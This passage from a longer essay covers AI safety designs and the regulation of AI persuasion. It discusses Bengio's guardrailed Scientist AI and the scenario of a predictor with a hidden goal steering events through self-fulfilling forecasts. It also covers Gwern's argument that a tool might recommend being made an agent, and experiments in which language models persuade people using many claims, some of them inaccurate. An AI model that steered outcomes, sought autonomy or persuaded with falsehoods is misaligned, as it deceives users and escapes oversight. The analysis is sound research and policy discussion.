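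The paper also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and systems in which several Predictors interact. It states what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. As of 2026, Scientist AI is a funded research programme with a formal argument about a machine that developers have not fully built. A more modest version could come sooner, since the 2025 paper suggests adapting existing language models to estimate whether another system's proposed action would cause harm.

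### Why tools may become agents

The writer known as Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. A tool has to wait for a person to approve each step, which makes it useless for some work. A program that advised a human share trader, for example, would be too slow to compete with one that placed its own orders within a millisecond. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can act to get the information they need and learn from the results.

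The economic part has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. But this doesn't show that agents are better at everything. Someone who wants to know whether a drug is poisonous needs an accurate answer, and may be happy to wait a minute and decide for herself. Even automated traders can work under tight limits on what they buy and sell.

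The disagreement about intelligence is harder to settle. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting text that people had already written, which counts against Gwern. Bengio and colleagues also take AlphaGo's games against itself as evidence that a machine with a good model of the world can produce its own training data. But AlphaGo learned by playing to win, and a program that prefers winning to losing has a goal by Bengio and colleagues' own definition, so its success is also evidence for Gwern. A better test would be whether a system trained only to predict can match agents at choosing informative experiments.

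Even if tools were as intelligent as agents, people could turn them into agents. Someone could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool might itself recommend being made an agent. If a company asks for the best plan to increase its sales, its most capable resource may be the AI, so the best plan could be to let the AI run the sales campaign.

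Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could do this, deliberately or by accident. Their main technical reply is a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates whether an answer would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. They say laws and security around the system are also necessary. In the 2026 design, ordinary code that people can inspect handles any action, such as a web search. This helps because a goal written in a program is much easier to find than one hidden in a neural network. But the person who writes the code may want something harmful, and the paper's guarantee doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor.

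### Competition between companies and countries

A company that sold only tools might lose customers to one that sold agents, and a country that gave up military agents might fear a rival that kept them. Bengio and colleagues say that this competition favours more autonomous systems even when everyone would be safer without them. Each competitor may prefer a world without dangerous agents but still build them because the others will.

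They conclude that only global coordination can solve the problem, and hope that countries will find it easier to agree if they can get most of the benefits of AI without agents. That hope depends on whether Gwern is right that agents are much more useful than tools. If tools can do nearly everything valuable, countries lose little by giving up agents and an agreement is realistic. But if Gwern is right, every country has a strong reason to cheat.

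Aguirre also wants hard limits that apply worldwide. *Keep the Future Human* says these limits would require international cooperation, though less than one might think, and would leave room for a very large AI industry. A ban on autonomy would be difficult to enforce, however, because the same model can answer questions in one building and run an agent in another. An inspector who examined only the model couldn't tell which it was doing.

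Besides proposing a safer design, Bengio has called on companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems, in a CBS News interview titled *We're racing towards huge dangers*. This is consistent with his research, since a safe machine does little good if someone else builds a dangerous one first.

### Answers that change what they predict

A machine that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who follow its answers. Suppose someone asks Scientist AI whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a probability of 5 per cent, customers stay calm and the probability is 5 per cent. If it publishes 90 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the probability rises to 90 per cent. Both forecasts would be correct once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the machine should give. A machine with a hidden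 goal could choose the higher forecast in order to ruin the bank and still be accurate.

The 2025 paper suggests asking the machine what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This gives a single forecast for the bank, but for a slightly different world, in which customers haven't read the forecast. In the 2026 version, the machine predicts the effects of publishing each forecast, and separate code chooses a forecast by a stated rule, such as preferring the one that does less harm. Somebody still influences the bank's future, but people can read the rule and object to it.

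The guardrail also compares giving an answer with withholding it. It withholds the answer if

ln(odds of harm if released / odds of harm if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a limit that people have set. If an answer would raise the probability of some specified harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the odds rise from 1/99 to 2/98 and the logarithm is about 0.70. With α at 0.5, the machine would stay silent. This assumes that silence is the safe choice, which it often isn't in medicine. A doctor who asks about an overdose at three in the morning needs an answer, and the paper says that such cases require a separate analysis.

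Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical example of how their strictest training requirement could prevent steering. In the example, a number can move up or down by one, in a world that works the same way if up and down change places. Published forecasts can push the number slightly. The requirement implies that any push at +3 must have an equal and opposite push at −3. A Predictor that steered the number towards 5 would have to push it upwards in both places, so the requirement rules it out. But a Predictor that steered towards 0 would push down at +3 and up at −3, which is allowed. The protection therefore depends on which outcome the machine would steer towards, and real events rarely have this kind of symmetry.

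These replies deal with a machine that might use its answers to pursue its own goals. They don't prevent people from trusting an honest answer too much. Experiments are needed to measure how much machines change people's minds in practice.

### What a ban on deduction would remove

According to Bengio, removing any one of intelligence, goals and affordances would prevent most ways of losing control of a machine. A broad ban on deduction would remove much of the machine's intelligence, so it might well prevent most of them. It would also have an advantage over tool AI, because nobody can build a planning agent around a machine that can't work out a plan.

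A ban on machine reasoning would have stopped MYCIN from using a Gram stain to reach a diagnosis and AlphaProof from writing its Olympiad proofs. Scientists couldn't ask a machine which experiment would best separate two theories. The ban would also remove a safeguard, since a machine has to reason about consequences to recognise that an action is harmful. It would not have applied to MCAS, which crashed two aircraft by following a fixed rule.

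Bengio and colleagues discuss a much milder limit on intelligence, confining a machine's knowledge to one field. Such a machine would be adequate for many scientific purposes. A system that knows only about proteins, for example, could still reason about them, but it would have trouble planning anything involving people.

Banning only reasoning through explicit steps would be as odd here as it was for MYCIN and the X-ray program. It would allow the Predictor's quick answers but forbid the Explainer, which sets out the argument in statements that people can check.

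## Experiments and laws on persuasion by machines

A machine can influence people without moving parts or deduction, so a ban on social influence would cover some machines that the limits on movement and deduction do not. An early example of such a machine is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist.

### Two machines that influenced people without reasoning

Weizenbaum built ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* says he named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a duchess. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the method. Key words in the user's sentence trigger rules that take the sentence apart, and other rules build a reply from the pieces. If a user types "It seems that you hate me", one rule takes the words between "you" and "me" and puts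 them into a ready-made question, "What makes you think I hate you?" The program would do the same with a made-up verb. If it finds no key word, it types something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark.

ELIZA draws no conclusion about whether the user is unhappy, so a ban on deduction would not have affected it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, but still wanted to talk to it in private. Such stories show that people confided in ELIZA, but not whether it changed what anybody believed or did.

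*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) measured whether people would follow a robot during a simulated fire. A robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room first. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the participants came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make a mistake.

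A hidden researcher was controlling the robot, according to Georgia Tech, where the team worked, so the robot did no reasoning. Paul Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, for its article *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that the team had expected only some people to trust the robot. With so few participants, the true rate could be a little lower than 100 per cent, but if it were 89 per cent, all 26 would follow the robot only about one time in twenty. The experiment had no human guide, so it doesn't support the newspaper's headline. Some participants may also have guessed that the fire wasn't real. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

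### Persuasion by the number of claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to change their view, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

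The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. A bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while an instruction to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories, both did worse than the bare instruction, although psychologists have recommended them for human campaigners. Giving the model information about the listener added less than one point, although many people fear such tailoring most.

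Each additional checkable claim was associated with an average of 0.3 more points of persuasion. The researchers checked the claims with another model, which they had validated against professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

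False claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In a second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people who are good at persuasion, including competitive debaters and professional charity fundraisers. Their four experiments included 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

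| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, though the increase could be due to chance. The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

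The AI normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, whereas the coached debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages of roughly human length at human speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Slowing the AI also gave people more time to think of objections, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the AI lost its lead because it made fewer claims. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were.

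The number of accurate claims was a poorer guide, accounting for 75 per cent. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up".

The last experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 bonus is much easier than setting up a monthly payment.

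Most of the change didn't last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation therefore has little lasting influence, but nobody has measured whether the effects of many conversations add up in people who use chatbots every day.

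Similar methods can change more stubborn beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

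Costello and his colleagues have since shown that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model whose safeguards had been removed. The model was as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and the ordinary version did nearly as well. But when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

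### Why giving reasons is also influence

The people in these experiments changed their minds mostly because a machine gave them reasons, or what looked like reasons. The ban on social influence therefore conflicts with the reason-giving criterion in practice as well as in principle. If a chatbot answers a man's questions about photographs of the moon landings and he stops believing the landings were faked, it has both justified its claims and influenced him.

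The experiments also give the criterion's supporters a reason to worry. If persuasion grows with the number of claims, a machine that gives ten reasons will usually be more convincing than one that gives two, even if some of the ten are false. Turing's examiner could judge each reply more easily than the people in these experiments could, because he asked about one line of verse at a time. The Court of Justice's preference for short explanations may have a similar advantage, since a refused customer can check two statements more easily than thirty-seven.

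### What the European Union forbids

No law passed so far bans influence altogether. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system that employs subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The prohibition applies even if the company did not intend to distort people's decisions. The article separately forbids exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that does significant harm.

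A chatbot would probably meet every condition if it falsely told a pensioner that his bank was about to fail and he moved his savings into a worthless fund. A chatbot that used a dubious statistic to win someone over to a new tax probably wouldn't, because it would be hard to show that one changed opinion is a significant harm. The article therefore applies more easily to fraud than to the political persuasion that Hackenburg's teams studied. Ordinary advertising remains legal, as does psychological treatment that follows medical standards and has the patient's consent. The article presumably doesn't cover ELIZA, since the Act leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people.

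Since 2 August 2026, another article of the Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's rules on AI companions deal more with relationships than with arguments. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that they took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, teaching and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction, so the rules might cover a tutoring program that became a pupil's confidant.

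Companies may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Nor may a service aim to replace human contact or get people addicted. No minor may have a virtual partner or virtual relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind. Users must also get a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full rules. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop without trying to keep the conversation going.

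Emotional companionship for adults remains legal. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) says the rules encourage companions for elderly people. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, but the authorities can shut a service down.

The rules also forbid content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism". This shows a danger in any law against influence, because a government can use it to decide which opinions a machine may support. Unlike a rule against fostering dependence, which protects users whatever they believe, a rule about values protects the government from users changing their minds.

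### California's rules and its ban on talking toys

California passed its first companion chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in October 2025. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the law covers systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations, but not chatbots that only handle customer service. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22602* (2025), a company must clearly tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled, but adults who know this can still use it for as long as they like.

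The rules for children are now much stricter. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that his parents are suing OpenAI, which they say gave him information about methods of suicide. OpenAI publicly supported the law.

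According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, companies must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The default settings for a child allow one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, turn off notifications, and prevent the chatbot from remembering earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Only a parent or guardian can change these settings.

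Switching off a chatbot's memory is a capability restriction in the strict sense. It makes a long relationship harder to sustain, but it wouldn't prevent a child from confiding in the chatbot. People confided in ELIZA, which remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children* reports that California has enacted a four-year ban on making or selling toys that contain a companion chatbot. A year earlier, Newsom had rejected a broader bill. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that the bill would have kept chatbots from everyone under 18 unless companies could ensure that they were incapable of sexual conversation or of encouraging self-harm. No developer can guarantee that about a language model, so the condition would have worked much like a ban.

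### A total ban or narrower rules

A total ban on influence has the advantage that nobody would have to decide where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. It would also have kept a chatbot away from Adam Raine. But it would forbid the conversations that weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and it would forbid attempts to change what a person does even where the new laws require them. A service in China must try to calm a user who seems to be in extreme distress and encourage him to seek help, and a chatbot in California must refer a suicidal child to a crisis service.

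The ban makes more sense for particular users and products. The ability to persuade adds little to a toy that talks to a four-year-old, and she can't judge what it tells her. California's ban on such toys does very little harm compared with taking a medical adviser away from a doctor.

For adults, rules about deception seem more promising. People in the persuasion experiments couldn't tell true claims from false ones, so they need someone else to check. If Costello's latest result holds up, requiring machines to be accurate would also weaken persuasion towards false beliefs more than towards true ones, which a ban on influence can't do. The requirement wouldn't stop a machine from misleading people with carefully selected facts. It would also be hard to enforce on disputed questions, where someone has to decide what counts as accurate.

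Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't necessarily make it less influential. Hackenburg and his colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Weizenbaum's secretary and the people who followed the robot through the smoke also knew that they were dealing with machines. Disclosure is still worth requiring because people have a right to know if someone they consider a friend is a machine, but lawmakers shouldn't rely on it to reduce machines' influence.

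The evidence is thinnest for rules about dependence. The persuasion experiments used strangers and typically lasted about 15 minutes, so they show almost nothing about what happens to a lonely teenager over six months. China chose a reminder every two hours and California chose a default limit of one hour, but neither number comes from these experiments. A useful study would give some families a one-hour limit and others a two-hour limit, then compare how the children slept and how often they saw their friends.

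The experiments suggest a further restriction on how fast and how much a machine can write when it is trying to persuade someone. This would be far milder than a ban, and in the 2026 study it reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of the coached debaters. But those debaters were still highly persuasive, and a company could run a million slow conversations at once, which no team of debaters could do.
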